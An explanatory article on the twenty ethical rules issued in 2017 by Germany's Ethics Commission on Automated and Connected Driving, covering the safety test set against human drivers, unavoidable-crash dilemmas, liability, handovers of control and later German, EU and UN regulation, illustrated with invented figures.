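# The twenty ethical rules in Germany's June 2017 report on automated driving

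## The commission, its report and the safety test for automated cars

Germany's Federal Minister of Transport and Digital Infrastructure appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of fourteen experts that drew up twenty ethical rules for self-driving cars. The commission first met on 30 September 2016 and presented its report on 20 June 2017. In an "automated" car, software does some or all of the driving. A "connected" car also exchanges data with other cars, roadside equipment or central servers. The rules cover the conditions under which the state may allow such cars on public roads, crashes that have become unavoidable, responsibility for damage, and the freedom and data of the people inside.

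Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. Dirk Heckmann, Eric Hilgendorf and Kay Nehm, a former federal public prosecutor, were also lawyers. Matthias Lutz-Bachmann and Christoph Lütge came from philosophy and business ethics, and Anton Losinger was an auxiliary bishop in Augsburg. Renata Jungo Brüngger of Daimler and Ulrich Eichhorn of Volkswagen came from the car industry. August Markl was president of the motoring club ADAC, and Klaus Müller chaired the federation of consumer organisations. Manfred Broy, Henning Kagermann and Armin Grunwald had expertise in the technology and its social effects. No member represented an association of pedestrians or cyclists.

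The commission divided its work among five working groups. Hilgendorf's group studied unavoidable harm, Heckmann's studied data, and Grunwald's studied the interaction between driver and machine. Lutz-Bachmann's group considered ethical questions beyond road traffic, and Kagermann's considered responsibility for software and infrastructure. The full commission met five times at the ministry in Berlin, questioned outside experts in January 2017 and took test drives in several manufacturers' experimental cars.

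The rules fill four pages of the printed report. The discussion that follows is more than four times as long, with eleven chapters of reasons and unresolved questions. It shows more clearly than the rules what the members were unsure about, and in places it qualifies a rule or is in tension with it.

### The twenty rules in brief

The commission printed its rules as a plain numbered sequence without subheadings. The grouping here is an addition, and the wording is a paraphrase.

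Safety and freedom

1. Automated driving serves first to make the roads safer for everyone, and after that to widen mobility.
2. Protecting people comes before all other considerations of usefulness, and a licence is justifiable only if the system promises less harm than human driving.
3. The state must license and monitor these systems, and may accept risks that technology cannot remove.
4. Laws on technology must balance personal freedom of choice against the freedom and safety of others.
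5. Designers must keep critical situations from arising in the first place.
6. Introducing safer systems may be an ethical duty, but a legal duty to use them is questionable.

Unavoidable accidents

7. Human life comes before animals and property.
8. Nobody can program a genuine choice between lives in a way that is beyond ethical question.
9. Cars must not select victims by personal features such as age, and nobody may offset one victim against another.

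Responsibility

10. Accountability moves from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and public decision-makers.
11. Product liability law applies, and manufacturers or operators must go on watching and improving the systems they have delivered.
12. The public has a right to information, and an independent body should review the guidance for programming.

Networks, security and data

13. Central control of all vehicles is questionable unless it safely excludes total surveillance and manipulation.
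14. Automated driving is justifiable only if attacks and system faults do not lastingly shatter trust in road transport.
15. Vehicle keepers and users decide whether others may have their vehicle data.

Control and learning

16. It must be clear at every moment whether the human or the system is in control.
17. Cars must almost never need to hand control back to the driver abruptly.
18. Software that goes on changing itself in use is allowable only where it makes driving safer and meets the safety requirements.
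19. In an emergency the car must reach a safe condition without human help.

Education

20. People should learn to use automated systems as part of their digital education, and learner drivers should train and take tests in them.

### Which cars, and with what legal force

The commission concentrated on the top two levels of the automation scale used by the German car industry association (VDA). At Level 4, the driver can hand over the whole driving task on defined types of road, within a defined speed range and in defined weather conditions. A Level 5 car drives itself on every road, at every speed and in every environment. Neither was on sale in any adequate form in 2017, and the commission admitted that it was working with assumptions. No car at the time had enough information to reliably estimate the outcome of each of several possible crashes.

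The names of these levels can confuse readers of the English version. In German, Level 3 is "hochautomatisiert" (highly automated) and Level 4 is "vollautomatisiert" (fully automated). The translators mostly used the international names, which are "conditional" automation for Level 3 and "high" automation for Level 4. "Highly" and "fully" automated in the German introduction therefore became "conditionally" and "highly" automated in the English one. In rule 1, however, they translated "vollautomatisiert" literally as "fully automated".

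The rules were not binding because the commission was an advisory panel, but Germany's federal government welcomed them in August 2017 and sent parliament an action plan (Bundesregierung, 2017). The government promised to keep the road traffic law under review and to balance the need for safety data against each driver's right to decide about their own data. It also planned to develop a catalogue of dangerous traffic scenarios, to be held by a neutral body, to continue the study of accident dilemmas, and to press for international standards. It promised that nobody would have to use an automated car.

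The federal government's most ambitious promise concerned how cars are programmed for unavoidable accidents. It wanted a legal framework that would make the commission's principles binding, which they were not yet. It emphasized three points: avoid such situations as far as possible, put preventing injury to people before preventing damage to property, and never rank people by personal characteristics. The ban on offsetting victims against one another is not among these three, though it appears in the government's summary of the report.

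### Less harm than human drivers

Four of the rules make up a test for letting automated cars onto the road. Rule 1 makes safety "for all road users" the main purpose, ahead of mobility and other benefits. The word "all" matters because a car can become safer for its passengers without becoming safer for the people it drives past.

Under Rule 2, the safety test, licensing an automated system is justifiable only if the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", a condition the commission called a positive balance of risks. This is the minimum, and the rule's further aim is to keep reducing harm until there is none. Because protecting people comes before every other consideration of usefulness, a manufacturer cannot defend a slightly more dangerous car by arguing that it saves commuters an hour a day.

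The report's discussion section is less strict than rule 2 about which benefits count. In it, the commission added up gains in mobility, safety and time, and found that from a purely utilitarian point of view they outweigh the risks at first sight. Rule 2 does not give saved time this role. The commission also said that an ethical assessment must consider how far people may surrender themselves to their machines, so it did not mean the utilitarian comparison to settle the matter alone. Rule 2, which is based on harm, is the better guide to what counts towards a licence.

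Rule 3 requires the state to apply the test through official licensing and continued monitoring. The English version makes the public sector responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of these systems, which is stronger than the German original. The German sentence does not mention safety. It makes the state responsible for the proper introduction and licensing of the systems, which is more a duty of oversight than a promise that the cars are safe.

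The same rule accepts residual risk. If the balance of risks is positive, dangers that technology cannot remove are no reason to keep automated cars off the road. As a precedent the commission offered the electronic lift, which at first cost jobs and frightened people, still breaks down now and then, and is one of the safest means of mass transport there is. (The comparison flatters the car somewhat. A lift has its shaft to itself.)

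Rule 5 limits which risks count as residual. Designers must use the state of the art to prevent critical situations, including dilemmas in which a vehicle must cause one of two evils that cannot be weighed against each other. The commission had ordinary engineering in mind: restricting cars to traffic they can handle, better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people at risk, "intelligent" roads, and above all a defensive style of driving that spares vulnerable road users. For example, a car that slows down beside parked vans may never be in a position where it must hit either a child who runs out or a cyclist in the next lane. Because the standard rises as technology improves, a risk that nobody could design away in 2017 may count as a defect ten years later.

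### An invented example

Suppose human drivers in some region seriously injure 1,000 people a year, and automated cars covering the same distance on the same roads would injure 700. The automated cars brake sooner and never have a drunk driver. But their software sometimes misclassifies a person carrying a large board or umbrella as a fixed object, and the car fails to slow down, an error that human drivers almost never make.

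| People seriously injured per year (invented figures) | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Inside cars | 700 | 350 |
| On foot or bicycle, familiar kinds of accident | 300 | 230 |
| On foot or bicycle, the new kind | 0 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 |

Rule 2 is satisfied, because harm falls by 30%. 120 people suffer an injury no human driver would have caused, but this does not count against the system as such. A good argument for this is that refusing the licence means accepting 300 more injuries a year, and it is hard to see why those people should matter less because they are hurt in familiar kinds of accidents.

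Even if automated cars reduce harm overall, rule 3 accepts the remaining risk only where it is technologically unavoidable. If a better sensor would distinguish a person with an umbrella from a lamp post, rule 5 requires the maker to fit it.

But if no such sensor exists, the rules offer the pedestrians little. Injuries inside cars have halved, while injuries to people on foot or bicycle have risen from 300 to 350, and these people neither bought the cars nor ride in them. Rule 2 does not specify how the gain should be shared or how deaths should be weighed against injuries, so if many of the 120 died, it would be unclear whether "harm" had fallen.

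The commission did consider how risk is distributed, but in its discussion of programming that keeps the number of victims low in an unavoidable crash. It thought such programming defensible if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Each person, not knowing who will be hit, then has reason to want the programming. The invented cars fall far short of that condition and could not be licensed if the commission had written it into rule 2. It did not, perhaps because hardly any new technology lowers everybody's risk by the same amount. A weaker condition, that no group of road users may end up worse off than before, would fit rule 1 and the concern for vulnerable people in rule 5, but the report does not include one.

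### How much safer, and how anyone would know

The commission did not set a margin. In its last chapter it asked how much safer than humans a system must be, statistically, before society accepts it, and which methods would establish this reliably. In the same passage it wrote that automated functions may not go into use "unless they are statistically safer than human drivers". This is stricter than rule 2, which requires only that a system *promise* less harm.

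A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters. Assume that human drivers cause roughly one death every 200 million kilometres. A test fleet no safer than they are has a probability of $e^{-n/200}$ of driving $n$ million kilometres without a death, which falls to 5% at about 600 million kilometres. Even a fleet with no deaths would therefore have to drive that far to rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that it is merely as safe as human drivers. A fleet that is 20% safer would probably cause some deaths over that distance. To have even a 50% chance of demonstrating its advantage, it would have to drive some 13.5 billion kilometres, over which human drivers would cause about 68 deaths. No manufacturer can do that before it has a licence. Injuries are more frequent and could be used to show an improvement sooner, but for deaths "promises" is the realistic word, because proof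 can come only after licensing, from the monitoring in rule 3.

Lawmakers have since chosen different benchmarks. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) compared the rules of the UN, the EU, Germany and the United Kingdom. (Co-author Markus Maurer had given evidence to the commission in 2017.) They found no explicit definition of "safety" or "risk" in any of them, but they did find a divide between relative notions of safety, on which some risk is tolerable, and absolute ones, on which none is.

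An older UN regulation, No. 157, and the EU's 2022 regulation use a relative standard, treating a risk as unreasonable if it is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The British act of 2024 has a similar standard. The most confused rules are in the German ordinance that implements the Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021, the law that permits driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Under one provision such vehicles must not endanger life and limb, and under another the authorities must withdraw a permit if they cannot rule out such a danger. Nolte and colleagues observe that this, taken literally, forbids the cars altogether. A third provision tolerates the level of risk that is typical of local traffic, and an annex calls for tests to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. The ordinance therefore contains three different standards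 (no danger, about as good as humans, and better than humans) and is less clear about residual risk than the commission was in 2017.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two texts with largely the same technical content, both covering Level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation is binding on countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China may turn into national law.

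The template has existed since 24 June 2026, when twelve parties, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, voted for it and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each party is now expected to start adopting some or all of it into its own law or explain in writing why it cannot, according to the US road safety agency's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026). The binding regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations treaty notice of 30 July 2026 gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than one-fifth do so (United Nations, 2026). It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, later than the "roughly one month" UN News had expected.

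The central principle of the UN's January 2026 draft is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The commission's test, a positive balance of risks, instead compared automated cars with human driving as it is, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

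The invented cars injure 700 people a year where actual drivers injure 1,000, so they pass the German test. If competent and careful drivers would injure only 600, the cars fail the UN test. Whether the stricter test is better is open to dispute. While regulators wait for cars that pass it, ordinary drivers injure 300 more people a year than the rejected cars would have. But the public may reasonably expect a product on general sale to be safer than an average that includes drunk drivers, and a strict test gives manufacturers a reason to improve their cars before launch.

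The UN drafts assess safety mainly through a procedure, relying more on management, argument and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, as Japan's representative explained in a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and submit a "safety case", a set of claims supported by arguments and by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case, and after the launch the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report serious events. This is close to rule 3, which also puts licensing first and monitoring afterwards, and it doesn't require complete statistics at launch.

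It still leaves much for the manufacturer to argue, including who the competent and careful driver is. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed explanatory guidance on this, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, and they might use either a reference driver or standards of behaviour. A further proposal in the same document adds that no single approach is presumed better. The choice could decide whether the invented cars pass the test. Comparing totals would hide the 120 people with boards and umbrellas, as it does under rule 2, whereas putting a reference driver into each traffic situation would reveal them, because that driver would have stopped.

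## Accidents that cannot be avoided

Designers who follow rule 5 will prevent most critical situations, but some crashes will happen anyway, and the car's software will be choosing a path in the last second before impact. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wrote rules 7, 8 and 9 for these cases, though its members did not fully agree on the reasons for them.

### People before animals and property

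Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person, as far as the technology allows. A car that can either hit a pedestrian or scrape along a row of parked vans must scrape the vans, whatever they cost.

The commission raised two counterexamples to its rule. Damage to property could mean an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a metropolitan region's power grid, and people might then be hurt far from the crash. The commission conceded that to minimise injuries consistently, a car would have to estimate the consequences of the damage and include any resulting injuries in its decision.

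It kept the rule because a simple rule that engineers can implement, and that prevents the most harm in most cases, is better than a refined one that nobody can yet build. The counterexamples also weaken the rule less than they seem to. Rule 7 calls for damage to property where this *prevents* injury, and hitting a substation does not prevent injury if the resulting blackout kills ten people. The examples therefore count against the shortcut "steer for the object", which a car with limited foresight will follow in practice. As cars get better at predicting consequences, manufacturers should rely on the shortcut less.

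Rule 7 mentions animals and property together, but a short chapter of the discussion separates them. The commission wrote that people have a duty to protect animals, though not as equals, because animals can suffer. The German Civil Code likewise gives animals a status of their own, although it applies the rules on property to them. In the commission's view, a car that can rule out injury to people should always accept simple, calculable damage to property to protect "highly developed animals". The commission did not say which animals are highly developed. Ruling out injury to people is also hard at speed, because swerving to miss a deer on a country road is seldom safe for the people in the car.

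### Why nobody can settle the choice in advance

According to rule 8, a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the particular situation to be standardized, partly because the people involved behave unpredictably. Such a choice also cannot be programmed so that it is "ethically unquestionable".

The argument depends on a distinction in German criminal law between whether an act was unlawful and whether the person who did it was culpable, meaning that they deserve blame. A driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may still find that a driver with half a second to react and no good option was not culpable. The court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and it excuses one person without approving what they did. A programmer writes the instruction months earlier, for every crash that fits a description. Excusing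 a driver who swerved therefore does not imply that cars should be programmed to swerve.

The commission illustrated the problem with a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or carry on and risk killing the children. In an automated car, a programmer or a self-learning system makes that choice. Even if the programmer picks the answer most people would endorse, somebody else has decided whether the person in the car lives. The commission warned that this, taken to its conclusion, would leave people "heteronomous", or governed by others, in matters of life and death. If the state prescribed the answer, it would also be acting paternalistically.

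This argument is persuasive about the driver's own life, since few decisions are more personal than whether to die for strangers, but much less so about the children, who never agreed to leave their lives to the driver's conscience. A car without a driver also has nobody to return the decision to. Its software must contain some instruction, even if only to brake hard and stay on the road, and on the hillside following it may kill the children. Rule 8 can't sensibly mean that manufacturers should leave such cases unprogrammed. It more plausibly limits what they may claim, since their programming is a general policy that may be defensible but will not be right in every case it covers.

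### Personal features and the Moral Machine

Rule 9 begins by prohibiting "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, so a car may not be programmed to hit a pensioner in order to spare a child.

Many people seem to disagree with rule 9. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the legal scholar Kirchmair (2023) contrasts the rule with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which Edmond Awad and colleagues asked over two million people whom a self-driving car should save. The possible victims included children and elderly people, doctors and homeless people, in groups of different sizes. Respondents preferred to save some kinds of people over others, which conflicts with the rule. Most also wanted the car to save five people even if one person would die as a result.

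There are several reasons not to write these answers into law. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray criticised the experiment's method and tested a version that let respondents choose to treat both groups equally, though respondents still preferred to save more people. Answers to a bare scenario may also change with its details. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made this point with the "trolley problem". Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. A survey that varies only the identity and number of victims will not detect this difference.

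Lawmakers would learn only what most people want, even from a perfect survey. If a majority would rather have cars hit homeless people than doctors, homeless people need protection from the majority. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the experimenters, has explained that the team included personal features to show how dangerous it is to look only at ordinary people's intuitions. Kirchmair still thinks ignoring such studies would be a mistake, because most people should be able to accept how the cars are programmed.

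### How the commission argued about numbers

The next two sentences of rule 9 seem to conflict. Nobody may offset victims against one another, but "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the rule's last sentence, people involved in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not. The commission tried to reconcile these sentences in chapter 1.6.

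The commission started from a judgment of 15 February 2006, in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner. The commission summarized the ruling as saying that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because that would treat those sacrificed as mere instruments. This position is based on Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. The commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute the position, but thought lawmakers should observe it.

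The commission then argued that programming a car differs from ordering a pilot to fire on a passenger plane. Whoever gives that order knows which passengers will die, while a programmer knows only probabilities and cannot identify the victims. The Basic Law might therefore permit programming that prefers damage to property over injury, injury over death, and fewer victims over more. The programming must reduce everyone's risk equally, which ensures that it was in the interest even of those who later die. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who cannot be identified beforehand but is still in everyone's interest.

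The comparison with vaccination works for the moment when lawmakers adopt a policy, but less well for the crash itself. Unlike a vaccine, which is not aimed at the people it harms, a car that follows the policy steers towards somebody its sensors have already detected.

The commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It wrote that any killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle remains wrong "without exception", and that nobody has a duty to be sacrificed for others. Hilgendorf, one of the commission's lawyers, had argued in 2015, in a passage that Kirchmair quotes, that saving many people cannot justify killing one, but that we must still keep the number of deaths as low as possible. On this view, lawmakers may choose the programming that kills the fewest people, even though each death still wrongs the person who dies.

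The commission then reopened the question for cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible. In those cases, it seemed reasonable to require the course that kills the fewest people. The members could not finish this discussion or agree on every point, and they recommended further study. They apparently wanted to distinguish people who are already in danger from someone the car would have to endanger. This distinction is fairly clear for a human driver who is already heading in one direction, but less clear for software that keeps recalculating its path, because going straight is as much a result of the calculation as swerving.

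### Three people ahead and one to the side

Suppose a car's brakes fail with three people ahead of it and one to the side, and whoever it hits will die. Ten such crashes happen each year in a region of a million people, 900,000 of whom travel only by car and 100,000 only by bicycle. Each year, 30 people die if the cars stay on course and 10 die if they swerve. Whether swerving meets the equal-risk condition depends on how often car travelers and cyclists are ahead of the failing car or to its side.

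| Who is where (invented figures) | Group | Deaths per million in the group, staying on course | Deaths per million in the group, swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may be anywhere | Everyone | 30 | 10 |
| Car users always ahead, cyclists always to the side | Car users | 33 | 0 |
| | Cyclists | 0 | 100 |
| Cyclists are 6 of the 30 ahead and 4 of the 10 to the side | Car users | 27 | 7 |
| | Cyclists | 60 | 40 |

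If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the positions, swerving cuts each person's risk by two-thirds, and the condition is met. If the person to the side is always a cyclist, swerving still saves 20 lives a year, but it shifts all the danger to cyclists, who previously faced none. The condition is then not met, and the programming does what the ban on offsetting is meant to prevent.

In the mixed case, the risk falls by 20 in a million for both car users and cyclists, which is a cut of three-quarters for car users but only one-third for cyclists. The commission required a reduction "in equal measure" without specifying whether the absolute or the proportional reductions must be equal. For its argument from each person's interests, the weaker condition that nobody ends up worse off would be enough, because a cyclist whose risk falls from 60 to 40 in a million has a reason to accept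 the programming however much car users gain.

Even in the easy case, the last sentence of rule 9 forbids the car to swerve if the person to the side is on the pavement and has no part in the traffic risk. The ban applies although everyone is equally likely to be that person and swerving would lower everyone's risk. The commission did not explain why its argument about reducing risk does not apply here.

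### Kirchmair's criticisms

Kirchmair complains that the commission never gave a consistent explanation of rule 9. It endorsed the hijacking judgment, distinguished automated driving from it because the victims are unknown, returned to the judgment by refusing to offset lives, and then considered an exception for people already in danger. This is a fair description. Hilgendorf's view explains all of these positions except the last. If nobody may offset lives, it is hard to see why the car may sacrifice the one person just because all four were already in danger.

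The other criticism comes from Kirchmair, who accuses the commission of mixing up different debates about the trolley problem. The commission wrote that lawyers already knew dilemma situations under that name, and cited a 1951 article by the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel. In Welzel's case, a runaway freight car is heading for a passenger train, and a railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. In 1915, Josef Kohler had described a driver who cannot stop and will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Both asked whether a court should punish the person afterwards, and both thought it should not. Foot and Thomson assumed that diverting the trolley is acceptable and tried to explain why killing is not acceptable in other cases where the same numbers would die and be saved. None of the four was asking what lawmakers should prescribe in advance for a whole fleet.

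The commission used the label carelessly, but it avoided the most serious mistake by explicitly refusing, in rule 8, to turn a court's later judgement into an instruction for software. Kirchmair also reads rule 8 as a warning against using the criminal lawyers' cases as direct models.

### Occupants and people outside the car

In chapter 1.7 the commission said that a car's occupants have no duty to give up their lives for others. It reasoned that imposing such a duty on people already in the role of driver or user would be incompatible with their dignity, so self-protection does not automatically rank below protecting the innocent. But it also repeated that people involved in mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not.

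The two statements are compatible if there is a difference between declining to die for someone and killing them to survive. A car does not have to drive off a cliff to spare someone on the road, but it must not escape an oncoming lorry by mounting the pavement and hitting a pedestrian. The hillside case is still difficult because staying on the road protects the person in the car but may kill the children, and the commission did not say whether children playing on a road are "non-involved".

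Lawmakers had a more practical worry, because a Mercedes representative had said in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. The ordinance that implements the 2021 Act therefore contains what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", in an annex to the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), as published by Gesetze im Internet. If a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering lives outside, it must not rank the people outside below the occupants. Manufacturers may therefore rank both groups equally. They may apparently also put the people outside first, though the commission would not have accepted a duty to do so. The ordinance protects other road users and uninvolved third parties equally in this situation, whereas rule 9 singles out the uninvolved.

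### Risk in ordinary driving

Kirchmair also doubts that the hijacked airliner is a useful model for road traffic. Shooting down the airliner means the targeted killing of everyone on board. A car may be able to count the people in its possible paths, but it will not soon be able to predict who would survive being hit, so it will often be comparing chances of avoiding harm.

Cars make such comparisons in ordinary driving too. Suppose a country's automated cars overtake cyclists 100 million times a year, often with a lorry coming the other way. If they leave a narrow gap, 4 cyclists and 1 car occupant die each year. With a wider gap, closer to the lorry, 2 cyclists and 2 occupants die. The total falls from 5 to 4, and no car ever selects a victim. But the occupants' risk has doubled, so the equal-risk condition, applied strictly, would forbid giving cyclists more room. Rule 5 asks designers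 to protect vulnerable road users and supports the wider gap. (Waiting behind the cyclist would be better still.)

The 2022 ordinance makes weighing risks part of the driving task. A car must recognise people, animals and objects around it, predict how they will move, assess the risks to everything the law protects, and brake or swerve accordingly. Weighing risks makes sense only if some risk is tolerable, so this requirement is hard to reconcile with the ordinance's literal ban on endangering life and limb.

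### What became law

Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which the 2021 Act added, requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of the different legal interests, giving human life the highest priority. If every alternative would harm human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. These requirements are close to the three points that the federal government emphasized in its 2017 response.

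Parliament left the ban on offsetting victims out of section 1e but did not require cars to save the larger number, so the instruction to "reduce harm" could support either policy. Kirchmair objects that this leaves a decision about life and death to manufacturers. A ban on counting lives would let the larger group die, while a duty to count them would make the state responsible for the deaths in the smaller group. In Kirchmair's view, the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights neither requires nor prohibits programming cars to save the larger number, so lawmakers must choose and give their reasons. German lawmakers have less freedom than this suggests, because most German legal scholars read Article 1(1) of the Basic Law as a strict ban on offsetting lives. For the same reason, a manufacturer cannot safely assume that offsetting is allowed because section 1e does not prohibit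 it.

Both texts are still in force. The latest amendments to the ordinance and to the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as published by Gesetze im Internet, date from 12 May 2026 and do not change these provisions. The rules have had little practical use so far. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service, found no significant numbers of Level 3 or Level 4 vehicles in Germany, although many cities were running trials.

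The one relevant change in the 2026 reform is that section 1e accepts EU type approval in place of a German operating permit, under the bill behind the reform, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). The EU's 2022 regulation also prohibits weighting by personal characteristics and ranking people outside the car below its occupants, and it does not address offsetting either. But it adds that cars should take account of how vulnerable road users are. This does not conflict with rule 9 in the case of a cyclist, since riding a bicycle is not a personal feature. But an elderly pedestrian is more vulnerable partly because of age and physical constitution, which rule 9 forbids the car to consider.

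## Who is responsible when the computer drives

Rule 10 concerns accountability for crashes, which automated driving shifts from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of the systems, and to the public bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted lawmakers and courts to follow this shift. The rule overstates the change by describing accountability as formerly the "sole preserve of the individual". As the commission noted in chapter 11 of the discussion, German law already held a car's keeper liable as well as its driver, and manufacturers liable for defective products.

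Rule 11 applies the principles of product liability to damage caused by an activated driving system. The commission concluded from these principles that manufacturers or operators must keep monitoring the systems they have delivered and improve them where this is technologically possible and reasonable. A manufacturer that discovers its three-year-old cars mistake wet tram rails for a kerb therefore cannot correct only next year's model. What counts as reasonable is open to argument, and may depend on cost, since updating the software in 200,000 old cars is much cheaper than fitting each one with a new sensor.

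### The airbag comparison

The commission regarded every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, so it had to explain whether manufacturers would be liable for every death. It compared automated systems with airbags and seat belts. When an airbag inflates improperly and kills somebody, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise such risks. A careful maker of automated cars likewise faces no special liability risk.

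The comparison separates what happened to the victim from how the manufacturer behaved. If every injury meant that the manufacturer had acted wrongly, a company whose cars injured 700 people where human drivers would have injured 1,000 would be liable for all 700 injuries and get no credit for preventing 300 others.

A maker's efforts to prevent faults matter more to its liability when the fault is in the design than when it is in manufacture. Under Germany's Product Liability Act, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless, so one airbag with a cracked part may be enough, however good the factory. Software has few manufacturing faults because every copy is the same, so disputes will mostly be about whether the design was as safe as the public could expect.

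German law determines who pays the victim, which the commission did not discuss in this passage. A car's keeper, meaning the person or company that runs it, is liable for injuries and damage from its operation even without fault. The only exception is force majeure, which, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, generally does not include a failure of the automation. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, parliament doubled the maximum liability for personal injury to €10 million.

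The shift in rule 10 therefore depends on whether the insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, these claims often fail because the insurer must prove a specific breach of duty and has limited access to the system's data. Keepers then still pay, through their premiums, for errors that rule 10 assigns to manufacturers. A new EU directive should help, because it explicitly makes software a product and eases the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to show. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and in May the German law was still a ministry draft.

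### A crash caused by a faulty map

In chapter 11 the commission listed ten parts of a connected road system and the parties that might be responsible for each, from drivers and garages to mobile networks and the makers of digital maps. A hypothetical crash shows how the duties divide among them. A road authority closes the right-hand lane of a motorway bridge for repairs. The next night an automated car, whose map still shows the lane as open, brakes too late and hits a worker.

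| What went wrong | Who answers for it on the commission's scheme |
|---|---|
| The authority never reported the closure | The public sector, as provider of roads and traffic management |
| The map company entered the closure on the wrong lane | The carmaker, which may turn to the map company |
| The correction was right but arrived too late | The telecommunications operator, within the guarantees it has given |
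| The sensors should have detected the barrier anyway | The carmaker |

Carmakers bear the largest share of responsibility because they answer for the functional safety of their vehicles. This includes the content and quality of all safety-related data the car sends or receives, even data bought from another company. The commission suggested that suppliers provide certificates. A map company would guarantee that its map is accurate to a level of confidence set by the carmaker, and messages between vehicles would carry similar statements about their integrity and maximum delay.

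Such guarantees help to settle who pays, but they cannot make the map safe to rely on. A map that covers 13,000 kilometres of motorway and is correct for 99.9% of them is wrong for 13 kilometres, and the worker may be standing on one of these. The commission therefore wanted manufacturers to consider how a car could keep its driver safe without any outside connection. It also proposed checking the on-board systems, the link to the server and whether critical updates are installed. If something is missing, the car should indicate that the automated function is unavailable.

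The commission left much of the detail to lawmakers. Suppliers, software developers and data operators need newly defined duties of care, and a single crash may have three of the causes in the table. Parliament must also decide who runs the server that first receives the vehicle's data. The commission's diagram gave this role to the manufacturer, but the members wrote that it was not an ethics commission's task to choose between the manufacturer and a neutral organisation.

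That was perhaps too modest of them. Whoever runs the server holds much of the evidence. In the bridge case, the server's records would show which version of the map the car was using, and the carmaker has an interest in what they show. If insurers already fail to recover money because they cannot get the data, then whether rule 10 works depends partly on who runs the server.

### A motorway journey at Level 3

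Rules 16, 17 and 19 deal with how control passes between car and driver. Germany had already legislated on this, and its first provisions on automated driving took effect on 21 June 2017, the day after the commission presented its report (Bird & Bird, *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance*, 2017).

Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, may drive at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, behind another vehicle. The law allows a person who switches it on to read email, but still treats that person as the driver. Section 1a(4) of the Road Traffic Act, reprinted in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, gives this status to anyone who activates such a function and uses it to control the car.

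Rule 16 requires the car to make it clear at every moment whether the driver or the computer is in control, and calls for a stored record, especially of each handover. The law similarly requires the car to log its position, when and for how long the system is active, and any request to take over. The commission also wanted international standards for these logs, since cars cross borders.

After twenty minutes, heavy rain begins to obscure a sensor. The system must detect that the driver will soon have to take over and alert her by sight, sound, touch or some other perceptible signal, with "sufficient" time to spare. The Act does not specify how long that is, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste put the usual notice at a few seconds. At 95 km/h the car covers 26 metres a second, so with five seconds' notice she has about 130 metres to put down the phone, look up and understand the traffic.

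Under rule 17, cars must be built so that an abrupt handover to the driver is almost never necessary. The commission explained in chapter 4 that drivers who may have to take the wheel at any moment get no benefit from the automation. The rule also calls for adapting machines to the way people communicate instead of training people to understand machines.

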